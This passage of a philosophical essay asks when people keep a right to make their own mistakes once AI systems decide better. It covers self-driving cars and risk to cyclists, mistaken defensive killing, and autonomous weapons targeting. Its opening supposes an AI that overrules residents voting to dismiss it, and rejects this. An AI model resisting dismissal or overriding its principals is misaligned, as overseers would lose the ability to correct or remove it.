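The arrangement would become alien rule if the AI used its knowledge of the residents to overrule them. Suppose 51 percent vote to dismiss it after a false rumour that it plans to close the central library, and it correctly predicts that most of them will want it back by spring. It may publish the figures for the library and ask for a second vote, but if the residents refuse, it has to hand over the accounts.

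## Risk to strangers: driving when a machine drives more safely

Most people harmed by a city's bad budget had a vote on it, but a cyclist has no say in whether the driver behind her steers his car himself or lets it drive itself. If he misjudges a junction, she may lose a leg, however much he values driving. The patient's claim to refuse surgery covers only choices about her own life. To justify steering the car himself, the driver needs a claim to expose other people to a risk that a machine would mostly spare them.

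### What the crash figures show

Waymo runs taxis without human drivers in several American cities and publishes their crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Per million miles, they had 0.01 crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates were 0.67 and 3.77. Average human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance.

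Some of those crashes would have hurt only the driver and his passengers. By Waymo's figures, 70 of the 841 involved a single vehicle. But 389 were collisions with other vehicles at intersections, and 179, about a fifth of the total, involved pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. So most of the extra risk is not for the driver alone to accept, because it also falls on people outside his car.

The company made this comparison itself. The comparison counts every crash on city streets, regardless of fault, but excludes freeways. The human benchmark is the average for all local drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones.

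Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide an independent check in *Rise of the machines*, a study of crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rates for injury crashes were 0.28 and 1.49. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction in police-reportable crashes of 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco.

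Teoh and colleagues also judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 driverless crashes. Per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. The larger drop is in the kind of crash a driver usually causes, though these percentages rest on only 2 and 13 crashes. Insurance claims track fault more closely than crash counts do. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than human drivers of recent models.

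About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate without making the cyclist any safer. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag goes off also fell by 82 percent, and its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. Teoh and colleagues found no clear improvement for cyclists, but they had only three crashes to analyze. Waymo's longer record has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65.

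A driver who is better than average adds less risk than the average figures suggest, but he still adds some if his car would drive better than he does. Most drivers would say they are better than average, though only some of them are right, and Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames this illusion for slowing the adoption of driverless cars.

A driver with the average human record on streets like these adds 0.20 serious-injury crashes and 3.1 injury crashes of any kind for every million miles he drives himself instead of letting the car drive.

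| Amount of driving | Extra serious-injury crashes | Extra injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| One trip of 10 miles | 0.000002 | 0.000031 |
| A lifetime of 500,000 miles | 0.1 | 1.55 |
| A million people driving 10,000 miles each in a year | 2,000 | 31,000 |

The bottom row overstates the number of separate crashes. Waymo's rates count crashed vehicles, so a collision between two of the million drivers appears twice. Crashes in American police reports involve an average of 1.8 vehicles. If the same average applied here, the 2,000 would be about 1,100 separate crashes.

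### Drunk driving and vaccination

In 2017 the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued that it is unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers, and that once they are, human driving should be illegal. A human who took the wheel would then be, in their words, "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". They thought people arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to endanger strangers who haven't agreed to it. They expected the law to change gradually, perhaps by requiring new cars to drive themselves, because people keep their cars for about ten years.

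The comparison with drunkenness needs an argument, and Bhargava and Berkey supply one in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They suppose that self-driving cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, take people where they want to go just as reliably, and put others at less risk. Today this is true at best of some trips in a few cities. They then appeal to the principle that if two means to an end work equally well and one puts other people at significantly higher risk of death or injury, a person must use the safer one, even if it costs him modestly more.

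They think this principle best explains why drunk driving is wrong. A drunk man can get home by waiting until he is sober or finding someone to drive him, which is only a nuisance. A driver whose car can drive itself gives up even less, since he can leave at the same time and take the same road.

The driver does lose the pleasure of driving. Bhargava and Berkey count this as a modest loss, like giving up a few more drinks, and point out that he can still drive on a private track. That seems right for most commuters but less convincing for a man who restores old cars, who may find a track a poor substitute for the road to the coast. But even if his loss is large, it doesn't follow that the cyclist has to bear the risk of his driving.

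The argument so far concerns what drivers ought to do. Bhargava and Berkey use compulsory vaccination to argue that the state may also intervene. Someone who refuses a vaccine may infect other people, and high vaccination rates protect even those who cannot be vaccinated. Self-driving cars should also protect people better as they become more common, because they can coordinate with one another. Bhargava and Berkey cite a European Commission report's estimates that the United States would save 1,100 lives a year if 10 percent of vehicles drove themselves, 9,600 at 50 percent and 21,700 at 90 percent. On these estimates, raising the share from 10 to 50 percent would save nearly twice as many lives per additional self-driving car as the first 10 percent.

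Bhargava and Berkey add that the usual objections to compulsory vaccination hardly apply to cars. A law about cars doesn't invade anyone's body, as a forced injection does. Vaccines also carry small new risks, whereas safer cars reduce a risk that passengers already face. Bhargava and Berkey conclude that the state could ban the production and sale of new human-driven cars for public roads. They would let people keep driving the cars they already own for a time, since many could not afford to replace them at once.

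The vaccination analogy may understate the case against the individual driver. Waymo's cars built their safety record in traffic full of human drivers, so much of the benefit evidently doesn't depend on everyone switching at once. The driver therefore can't excuse himself by saying that his choice makes no difference until others switch.

### Ratoff's defence of the driver

The philosopher William Ratoff replied to Sparrow and Howard in 2022. He starts from Mill's harm principle and reads "harm to others" as a violation of their rights. A woman who divorces her husband may make him miserable, but the state should not stop her, because he has no right that she stay. Ratoff's argument is short:

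1. The state may forbid an activity only if it violates the rights of third parties.
2. A person who drives himself on public roads, instead of using a self-driving car, violates nobody's rights.
3. So the state may not require people to use self-driving cars.

Ratoff allows that people might still have a moral duty to use self-driving cars. On his view, someone who drives anyway may therefore have a right to do wrong. This right respects Galston's limit because it doesn't extend to violating anyone else's rights. The whole argument depends on the second premise.

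Sparrow and Howard would reject that premise. As Ratoff reads them, people have a right not to be subjected to unnecessary risks by others. He calls a risk unnecessary if some alternative has the same benefits without it. He accepts that such a right explains why the law may forbid drunk driving and may require indicator lights instead of hand signals. But he denies that every unnecessary risk violates it. If he runs on the pavement instead of on the treadmill in his garage, he might knock someone over, but he surely wrongs nobody by going. He concludes that the right covers only risks above some threshold.

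He then argues that choosing to drive falls below the threshold, by comparing it with a drive for pleasure. Let X be the risk that a human driver imposes on others, and Y the smaller risk from a self-driving car. Someone who drives for pleasure instead of staying at home adds a risk of X. Someone who drives to work instead of letting a self-driving car take him adds only X minus Y. If the pleasure drive violates nobody's rights, the drive to work can't either, because it adds less risk. On Waymo's figures for serious-injury crashes, X is 0.21 per million miles and X minus Y is 0.20.

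The arithmetic is correct, but Bhargava and Berkey would deny that the pleasure drive is innocent. They accept that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is already wrong in many cases, which most people will find hard to believe.

A less demanding reply is that the Sunday driver seems innocent partly because, until now, he could not have had his outing without the risk. He could have stayed home and watched television, but that is no substitute for a trip along the coast. Once his car can drive itself, he can have the same views and sea air at a fraction of the danger to others, and most of the risk he adds by steering becomes unnecessary. We came to tolerate pleasure drives when drivers had no such choice, so our tolerance is weak evidence that steering for pleasure is still permissible once they have one.

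Ratoff also relies on the odds of hurting anyone being tiny, but he misstates the death rate. He cites 32,675 road deaths and 3,026 billion miles of driving in the United States in 2014, and reports this as one death for every 1.08 million miles. His totals actually give 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles, or one for every 93 million. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a similar figure of 1.13 per 100 million miles for 2018. The correction helps Ratoff's argument, because driving is about 86 times less deadly than he wrote. The low death rate also explains why Waymo does not report deaths separately. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths, too few for a useful comparison.

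### Where the threshold could go

Whether the driver exceeds a threshold depends on how much of his driving we count. On a ten-mile trip, he adds about a two-in-a-million chance of a serious-injury crash, which looks trivial, but over a lifetime he adds about a one-in-ten chance. A million drivers like him add 2,000 such crashes in a year.

Ratoff mostly considers single trips, and says that even a drive across the country would carry a minute risk. But a single drunk trip is not very dangerous either. He cites figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showing that 10,497 people died in alcohol-impaired crashes in 2016, or 28 percent of all road deaths. To get a risk per mile, we have to assume what share of miles people drive drunk. Suppose it is one in 20, which is probably far too high. At an overall rate of 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles, drunk driving would then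 lead to about 6.3 deaths per 100 million miles and other driving to about 0.9.

The drunk driver would be about seven times as deadly as the others, but driving ten miles home from a bar would add only about one chance in two million of a death. If people drove only one mile in 100 drunk, he would be nearly 40 times as deadly, and the trip would still add only about one chance in 300,000. Either way, he will almost certainly get home without hurting anyone, but he still wrongs the people he passes. A driver can therefore violate people's rights even when the risk on one trip is small.

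Compared with a self-driving car, a sober driver looks much like a drunk driver in relative terms, since human drivers had about 20 times as many serious-injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars and more than five times as many injury crashes. In absolute terms, though, driving himself would add at most 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles even if self-driving cars never killed anyone, which is less than a sixth of what a drunk driver adds by drinking. Ratoff could therefore set his threshold between these two added risks. Bhargava and Berkey would object that their analogy doesn't need the two risks to be equally large, and that an increase of even 5 or 10 percent is significant when it affects a large population.

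Ratoff's example of hand signals makes it hard to defend a risk threshold that forbids them but permits human driving. He thinks that a driver who signals by hand adds a significantly larger risk than one who only declines to use a self-driving car. By driving himself instead of using a self-driving car, the average driver adds 0.20 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Signalling by hand would add the same risk again only if it nearly doubled his own crash rate, from 0.21 to 0.41. Hand signals are unlikely to be that dangerous. A threshold low enough to forbid them would probably forbid human driving too, at least for anyone with access to a self-driving car.

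A purely relative test, by contrast, would forbid too much. Running on the pavement is many times riskier to strangers than running on a treadmill in a garage, which poses almost no risk to them, but nobody should force runners indoors. Adding up the harm across a population isn't enough either, because almost any harmless-looking habit injures somebody if enough people have it. The total enjoyment people get from driving also grows in proportion to the number of drivers.

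Dividing the total among the drivers again is more useful, because we can then compare each driver's risk with what he gets from steering. Two thousand crashes a year among a million people is a 1 in 500 chance for each driver each year. The runner gets fresh air and exercise at a much smaller risk, while a commuter who would rather be reading gets nothing from driving himself.

This suggests that the right is one to reasonable care, meaning a claim that other people not endanger us when they could avoid it with little sacrifice. It covers drunk driving and hand signals but does not restrict the runner. It also explains why a drunk driver wrongs people even on a trip that was very unlikely to hurt them. If people have this right, Ratoff's second premise is false of the commuter once a self-driving car costs him no more than his present one, and the state may restrict him without abandoning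 the harm principle. The premise would still be true of a district nurse who cannot afford such a car and has to reach her patients.

Ratoff warns that if the state could coerce people just to promote the greater good, it could also prosecute people who survive a suicide attempt, if that did enough good. This is a fair objection to justifying a ban on human drivers by its overall benefit. A right to reasonable care doesn't have this implication, because it restricts the driver only to protect the people around him.

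### Mutual benefit and consent

The driver might answer that everyone who uses the roads imposes risks on others and benefits from other people's driving. The cyclist relies on ambulances and deliveries, and perhaps she drives at weekends. This is a good defence of ordinary driving as long as nobody can have the ambulances without the crashes. But if self-driving vehicles can bring her the same deliveries more safely, the extra risk of human driving benefits only the driver, who gets enjoyment or a sense of control.

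The defence is stronger between enthusiasts. Two people driving a mountain road for pleasure each accept a risk from the other in return for that pleasure. A child walking to school gets no such pleasure and can hardly endanger a driver in return. As more people let their cars drive them, the exchange also becomes less fair to those who have switched. They no longer impose most of the risk they once did, but the remaining human drivers still impose it on them.

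The driver cannot appeal to the cyclist's consent either. She knows the road is dangerous, but she has to get to work somehow, and knowing that others may be careless does not give them permission to be. Someone who walks home through a district known for muggings has not agreed to be robbed. Consent does justify the risks on a racetrack, where everyone knows the dangers and can easily stay away.

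A vote comes closer to consent. Suppose a city votes to keep its streets open to human drivers even though self-driving cars are cheap and plentiful. On Stilz's account, losing this vote does not put a cyclist under alien rule if she accepts the city's way of deciding. Cities already make comparable choices when they set speed limits. The vote might give the driver a legal liberty to drive, and it is a better answer to the cyclist than his enjoyment of driving.

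But Wellman's objection to unjust majorities applies here too. If driving for fun violates the cyclist's right to reasonable care, her neighbours can't cancel that right by outvoting her. The vote carries most weight where people can reasonably disagree about what care requires, for example because they disagree about how much drivers would lose. It carries less if most who voted to keep driving rarely walk or cycle.

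### Letting people steer

The AI could protect the cyclist without a ban on human driving. It could let the driver steer and override him only when he was about to hit someone. He would still be driving, and he would have little reason to object, since he doesn't want to hit anyone either.

Present systems of this kind prevent far fewer crashes than self-driving cars do. According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle in front, and these make up about a quarter of all crashes. It therefore prevents roughly one crash in eight, whereas Waymo's cars avoid about four in five injury crashes. A more capable AI could prevent many more, but it would still have to rescue drivers from situations it would have avoided if it were driving, such as entering a junction too fast to stop.

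How much this matters depends on the risk that remains. If an AI that stepped in at the last moment made a human driver almost as safe as a self-driving car, a ban would take a great deal from the man with the old cars while making the cyclist only slightly safer, so he should be allowed to keep driving. If he remained several times more dangerous even with the AI's help, her claim to reasonable care would be a good reason to ban him from driving on the streets she uses.

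The state could also make driving more expensive. While self-driving cars still cost more than ordinary ones, Bhargava and Berkey suggest tax credits for buyers, an extra tax on new human-driven cars, and a scheme to buy back old ones. These measures would persuade many people to switch without forcing anyone. But a tax on driving would let rich enthusiasts go on endangering strangers for as long as they could pay, and collecting the tax would not make those strangers any safer.

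Reserving some roads for enthusiasts may serve them better. A town could close its coast road to everyone else on Sunday mornings, so that the man with the old cars could drive it alongside people who had come to do the same.

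## Mistakes in killing

The driver who restores old cars hopes to hurt nobody, and on almost every trip he succeeds, but the weapons operator intends to kill the people in the truck. If the truck is carrying rockets to fire at a village, she may have good reason to. If the targeting system is right that the truck is carrying civilians, she kills people who have done nothing to lose their right to live.

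Hardly anyone thinks people have a right to kill the wrong person. Courts often decline to punish those who do so by honest mistake, so people who use lethal force have some room to err. But this does not entitle them to remain the ones who decide.

### What the law forgives

In *R v Williams* (1983), a man on a bus saw another man wrestling with a youth who was calling for help. He got off and, after an argument, punched the other man in the face. In fact the youth had just robbed a woman and the other man had caught him. A jury convicted the passenger of assault, but the English Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the jury should have judged him on the facts as he honestly believed them to be.

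People could defend the passenger in four ways. They could say he has an excuse, meaning that he acted wrongly but does not deserve blame. They could say the evidence justified him, because punching the man was right given what he could reasonably know. Philosophers call this an evidence-relative permission. They could say he had a fact-relative permission, which depends on how things really are, but this would be true only if the man had really been attacking the youth. Or they could say he had a claim-right, so that others had a duty not to stop him.

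Suppose another passenger had watched the robbery from the top deck. She may grab his arm before he throws the punch, just as a passer-by may disarm the gunman who honestly mistakes a stranger for an assassin. An excuse or an evidence-relative permission might protect him from punishment, but neither obliges her to let him go ahead.

Laws differ on which mistakes excuse a killing, and a killing that is not a crime can still be a civil wrong against the victim. English criminal law generally acquits someone who honestly but unreasonably believes he is under attack, provided that his force would have been reasonable if he had been right. Many American states require the belief to be reasonable as well as honest. In 1998 a police officer in Sussex shot dead James Ashley, who was naked and unarmed, during a night raid on his flat. A criminal court acquitted the officer of murder. In 2008 the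 House of Lords let Ashley's family sue the police for battery, and held that in a civil case the mistake had to be reasonable as well as honest.

The best-known wartime example concerns General Lothar Rendulic, who commanded German troops retreating through northern Norway in 1944. He expected the Soviet army to follow, so he ordered his men to remove the inhabitants of Finnmark and destroy their houses. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) covers his trial before an American tribunal at Nuremberg, including the plea of military necessity. The tribunal thought that, in hindsight, the destruction had probably been unnecessary. It acquitted him on this charge because he could honestly have thought it necessary given how things looked to him at the time. (He still went to prison for other crimes. The Jewish Virtual Library gives his sentence as 20 years.)

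Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule. A related test, for attacks that endanger civilians, is what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information. Courts use these tests to judge decisions afterwards. Neither gives the commander grounds to complain if someone better informed steps in beforehand. If a superior had known that the Soviets were not coming and cancelled the order, Rendulic would have lost nothing he had a right to, and the people of Finnmark would have kept their homes.

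Fewer of an operator's mistakes are also reasonable when she has a reliable AI. Once the system has reported that the truck is civilian, she needs a good reason to disbelieve it. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and to take feasible precautions when they choose their weapons and methods. Ignoring an available system that identifies targets more accurately is hard to reconcile with either duty.

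### Liability and necessity

A person is liable to harm if they have lost their right not to suffer it, usually because they are responsible for an unjust threat. On some views, very little responsibility is enough. *Necessity and Other-Defence* (Eggert 2024) discusses Jeff McMahan's example of a careful driver whose well-maintained car veers towards a pedestrian after a freak accident. The pedestrian can save himself only by blowing up the car with a grenade. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to be killed because he chose to drive, whereas the pedestrian did nothing to create the danger. The civilians in the operator's truck threaten nobody, so they are not liable, whatever she believes.

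Defenders can also make mistakes when they have identified the attacker correctly. The necessity requirement forbids them to inflict more harm than it takes to stop the threat. If a man is trying to kill a woman and she can stop him by knocking him unconscious, she may not kill him.

Suppose a man with a knife runs at a security guard. The guard can save himself only by shooting the man dead. But the building's AI can drop a steel shutter between them, which would at worst bruise the man's shoulder. May the guard still shoot?

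### When someone else could do less harm

Whether defensive harm is necessary depends on whose options count. Eggert distinguishes an agent-centred view of necessity, which compares only one defender's options, from a target-centred view, which compares the options of every available defender. Suppose that X can stop an attack by inflicting either ten or five units of harm, and Y can stop it by inflicting three. On the agent-centred view, X may inflict five, because X has no less harmful option, but on the target-centred view nobody may inflict more than three.

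Eggert defends the target-centred view with a second version of the driver case, in which a bystander can and will press a button that raises spikes from the road, stopping the car and only injuring the driver. It seems wrong for the pedestrian to throw the grenade anyway. Defensive force is meant to stop a threat, not to punish anyone, so the driver should suffer no more than stopping the threat requires, whoever acts. Eggert adds that luck largely determines what a defender can do, such as whether a weapon is within reach or the attacker has a weak knee, so there is no good reason to count one person's options and ignore everyone else's.

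If this is right, the guard may not shoot once he knows that the shutter will fall. If an AI could usually stop attacks with less harm, people would lose many of their current permissions to kill. They would lose them even though the AI had no authority over them, just as the bystander with the button has none over the pedestrian.

The guard might reply that it matters to him to defend himself. Michael Robillard has argued that people who fight back defend their honour, and that this can justify force which would otherwise be unnecessary. This is plausible for someone who scratches at an attacker she has no hope of stopping. But Eggert thinks she may do so because the attacker is determined to go on wronging her, which is why her resistance is hopeless. The guard's shot would be excessive rather than hopeless, because the shutter would save him. Eggert also doubts that people lose honour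 by accepting help. The argument helps the operator less than the guard, because nobody in the truck is attacking her.

The guard has a better reply if he cannot know whether the shutter will fall, because he then keeps his evidence-relative permission to shoot. Eggert thinks the risk a person must accept while waiting for help depends on how bad the threat is and whom his defence would hurt. A man on a trolley track who will die unless he diverts the trolley or is rescued may divert it, even if doing so breaks a bystander's leg and a rescuer will probably arrive in time. If the trolley would only break both his legs, he may have to wait for the rescuer instead of breaking the bystander's foot.

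An AI with a long record removes much of this uncertainty. If the shutter has worked in 999 of 1,000 tests, a guard who waits accepts about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a stabbing to avoid an almost certain killing. Many people would not require him to accept even that chance to spare a would-be murderer. Asking him to accept it seems much more reasonable if the man with the knife is a delirious patient who has wandered off a ward. Eggert similarly thinks that defenders owe more to attackers who are barely responsible.

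Defenders may also have to find out what help is available. On Eggert's account, a victim who could get a rescuer to act less harmfully may have a duty to try, unless trying would be too great a burden. So the guard should press the button that summons the AI if he has time. If he disconnected the AI last month because he preferred to handle trouble himself, shooting may now be his only option, but he is partly to blame for that.

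The target-centred view applies only when the defenders could stop the same threat. If the AI could prevent a different stabbing across town by breaking someone's finger, this would not make the guard's shot unnecessary. The view also applies to soldiers who share a target. The operator must not blow up the truck, even if it is carrying rockets, when the AI can stop it just as surely by disabling the engine.

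Philosophers disagree about whether unnecessary force wrongs an attacker. Internalists think he loses only his right against the harm needed to stop him. Externalists think he can be liable to more, so killing him unnecessarily may be wrong without violating his rights. If externalists are right, the guard's shot may have violated nobody's rights. Galston's limit on the right to do wrong might then leave the guard a claim that nobody grab his arm. But surely someone who knows about the shutter may grab it. So either the internalists are right, or saving a life can justify preventing even a wrong that violates no rights.

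### Refusing to be rescued

There is a right to err in defensive killing, but it belongs to the person in danger. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, imagines a man in a lift whose enemy is sawing through the cable. A passer-by with a rifle could shoot the enemy, but the man in the lift is committed to non-violence and tells her not to. Many philosophers think she must then not shoot, provided he understands the situation and nobody is coercing him.

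Parry compares a victim who refuses to be defended to a patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Both will die without help, and both may refuse it. In Parry's view, people can stop others from using their own good to justify an action, much as they can stop others from using their property. This gives a person a claim against an AI defender too. If a woman tells her AI bodyguard not to kill the man who is about to kill her, it should obey, even if she will die and is making a mistake by her own standards.

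Her refusal covers only her own life. In another of Parry's cases, five people are in the lift, four refuse to be defended, and one wants to live. The passer-by may shoot, because the four have no authority over the fifth person's life.

A single refusal can still matter if the rescue would harm bystanders. Suppose that saving five lives is just enough to justify a rescue that will kill one innocent person as a side effect. If one of the five refuses, Parry thinks the rescuer can no longer count that life. Four lives are too few, so the rescue becomes impermissible even though four people want it. An AI deciding whether to defend a village would therefore have to know who had refused and leave them out when counting the lives it would save.

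The guard cannot justify shooting by refusing the shutter. If he refuses, the AI may not drop it to save him, and shooting then seems to be the only way to save his life. But he could still accept the shutter, and even the agent-centred view counts every option open to the guard himself. Apart from the guard's own good, the AI also has reason to drop the shutter to protect the attacker from his bullet. The guard may give up only his own protection, so if he refuses the shutter, he must also hold his fire.

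### Thirty more deaths

Giving operators a right to err would mean more wrongful killings if an AI made fewer mistakes. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 engagements and kills one person in each, and that human operators choose the wrong person 5 percent of the time and the AI 2 percent of the time. The humans would wrongly kill 50 people and the AI 20, so 30 more people would be wrongly killed if the army left the choice to humans.

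Averages like these can mislead. According to *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, a weapon's reliability depends on where an army uses it. Suppose 900 of the engagements are in open desert, where the AI errs 1 percent of the time, and 100 are in towns, where it errs 11 percent of the time. It still wrongly kills 20 people, 9 in the desert and 11 in towns. If humans err 5 percent of the time everywhere, they would wrongly kill only 5 people in towns. The army would do best to use the AI in the desert and humans in towns, which would reduce the wrongful deaths to 14. This doesn't help the operator, because the AI is better than she is at judging the truck in front of her.

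Some of the AI's 20 victims might not have been among the 50 people whom humans would have killed, and they could object that the army sacrificed them to save others. Simpson and Müller (2015) take this objection seriously in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They defend the use of autonomous weapons in war by asking whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, rather than by counting the total number of lives saved.

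They use an example from the philosopher James Lenman and add policies of their own to it. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and a government can choose between several ways of reducing the total risk.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
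| Shift the risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Help some people more | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than halving it, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die so that others can be safer. Helping some people more is also unequal, but it leaves everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think good enough autonomous weapons would be like this last policy, because the army's own soldiers would no longer risk death in combat and enemy civilians would face a smaller risk than they do from human soldiers.

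They require that the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the remaining risk be as low as technology allows. On the invented numbers, the AI meets the first condition if the risk falls for everyone. If it often mistook farm tools for rifles, farmers might be in more danger than before, and they could fairly object even though it killed fewer people overall.

Simpson and Müller wrote to defend autonomous weapons, not to forbid human soldiers from choosing targets, but their second condition seems to apply to humans as well as machines. Like a commuter who insists on steering, an army that keeps human operators when it could use the AI exposes others, in this case civilians, to an avoidable risk.

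They also borrow Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which can be permissible, and violating it, which cannot. They compare the deaths that even a good weapon causes to the deaths when a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge. If nobody could have built a better AI, its 20 wrongful killings might infringe the victims' rights without violating them, and there might be nobody to blame. The army could not say the same about the other 30 deaths, because it could have prevented them by letting the AI choose.

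### The soldier critics imagine

Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger under control. Heller is replying to doubts, which many people will share, about whether a machine could understand a battlefield better than a person.

Human Rights Watch gave the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. It argued that a soldier would understand her fear and recognise the game, whereas a machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller grants that if the toys look real and her words are unclear, a human is better at working out what is happening. But he then makes the example more realistic. The soldier is a new recruit who has not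 slept for 36 hours and has just watched a friend die. The children are fifteen, and there is fighting all around him. He may mistake the mother's fear for anger, or fire before thinking.

Experiments support Heller's doubts. In studies by Joshua Correll and colleagues, participants briefly saw images of Black and white men holding guns or harmless objects such as phones, and had to decide quickly whether to shoot. They mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. American military cadets made a similar error after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In other experiments, operators of the Patriot air defence system judged the same information about an aircraft differently depending on the order in which they received it.

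Heller is arguing about who decides better, and in the operator's case it is already settled that the AI does. The evidence still weakens one argument for keeping her in charge. The decision would go to actual soldiers, who are sometimes exhausted and frightened, though people who trust human judgement in war often imagine someone who notices that a boy is only playing. If an AI could recognise the game more reliably than those soldiers, human understanding would be a reason to value what a soldier sees, but not to let him shoot despite the AI's warning that he has misunderstood.

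### A human who bears the decision

The people in the truck may have a claim to something besides accuracy. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) argues that letting an AI make some high-stakes decisions about people degrades their dignity, even if it decides exactly as human experts would. On this view, a court that might send a man to prison for life owes him a judge who sees him as a particular person, understands what the sentence will do to him and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. An AI cannot do it, he argues, partly because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. An official who merely reads out the AI's verdict doesn't do it either.

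The argument concerns people such as doctors and judges, who already have duties to the person they are deciding about. Susienka treats autonomous weapons as a separate topic, and a soldier does not owe an enemy the care that a doctor owes a patient. But killing someone is at least as serious as imprisoning him, which raises the question of whether the army owes its targets a human decision too.

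Heller would say targets already get a human judgement, because people decide what kinds of target a weapon may attack. That would not satisfy Susienka, who wants someone to judge each person targeted. Artillery crews have not met that standard for more than a century. Simpson and Müller think people stopped seeing artillery as disrespectful once they got used to it, and they expect the same to happen with robots. But people can get used to things that are wrong, so familiarity doesn't show that the targets have no complaint.

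Even if the army owes its targets a human decision, that claim belongs to the people in the truck, and they may waive it. Susienka would allow people to have an AI judge if they preferred one. If the passengers learned that a human was two and a half times as likely as the AI to kill them by mistake, most would surely choose the AI. The operator could not then insist, for the sake of their dignity, on making the decision himself.

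Even if the passengers in a truck insisted that a human decide whether to fire on it, they would not be giving that person a right to err. A defendant may have a right to a jury, but this gives the jurors no right to convict an innocent person. The army could respect the passengers' claim by requiring both the AI and a human to approve every strike. The human would have to look at what was known about the passengers and take responsibility for killing them, but she could not fire on a truck that the AI had classified as civilian.

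This arrangement only works if the human really makes a judgement. Susienka doubts that people would often overrule an AI, and cites Karen Yeung's warning that human supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for systems they barely control. An operator with four seconds to approve each strike would bear little moral responsibility, though she might well go to prison if something went wrong.

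Susienka also thinks that people who hand over such decisions damage their own dignity, because they stop exercising moral judgement and taking responsibility for their society. Concern for her own dignity may give the operator a good reason to take part in the decision, but it cannot give her a claim to fire against the AI's advice. She may not sacrifice the passengers' lives to exercise her judgement, just as a surgeon may not operate badly on a stranger to keep her skills up.

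### Holding fire

So far the operator has wanted to fire when the AI said not to. Now suppose the AI correctly classifies a truck as military and she refuses to fire. She may doubt the classification, or she may believe it and be unwilling to kill.

If she doubts it, invented numbers again help compare the two powers she might have. Suppose that 500 military trucks and 500 civilian trucks pass through her sector. The AI misclassifies 2 percent of each kind, she misclassifies 5 percent of each, and their errors are independent.

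| Who can order a strike | Civilian trucks hit | Military trucks missed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 10 | 10 |
| The operator alone | 25 | 25 |
| Only both together | 0.5 | 34.5 |
| Either one | 34.5 | 0.5 |

Compared with the AI acting alone, the army hits 9.5 fewer civilian trucks if a soldier can overrule the AI to hold fire, and 24.5 more if she can overrule it to fire. This is a strong reason to let her overrule it only to hold fire. This arrangement also fits the rule in the 1977 protocol that soldiers must treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt.

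But holding fire lets 24.5 more military trucks through. If each civilian truck carries four people, her veto spares 38 civilians. If each missed military truck goes on to kill more than about one and a half people, the veto leads to more deaths than it prevents, and a truck full of rockets could easily kill more than that. Most people think it is worse to kill civilians than to fail to stop someone else from killing them, so the army might accept some extra deaths to avoid killing civilians itself, but it would be hard to justify accepting several times as many deaths.

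The benefits of her veto belong to civilians, so an army could give her the power for their sake and take it away if the AI improved. To have a claim of her own, she needs a different argument, and the best candidate is the argument from integrity:

1. A person's deepest moral commitments are part of what makes her life her own.
2. Someone who forces her to kill against those commitments makes her carry out an act that she rejects.
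3. If she refuses, she withholds her help from the people in danger, but she does not attack them.
4. So others should not force her to kill, even if she is wrong to refuse.

In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought that Jim should probably accept, but that he cannot decide just by counting the dead, because he has a responsibility for his own actions that he does not have for the captain's. Someone could agree that Jim should shoot and still think it would be wrong to force him to at gunpoint.

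The same argument does not protect a decision to fire. An operator may be just as committed to defending her comrades, and may feel that she betrays them whenever she lets a suspicious truck pass, so her integrity may be at stake too. But if she is wrong, she preserves it by killing people who have done nothing to her, whereas an operator who refuses to fire asks only not to be used to kill.

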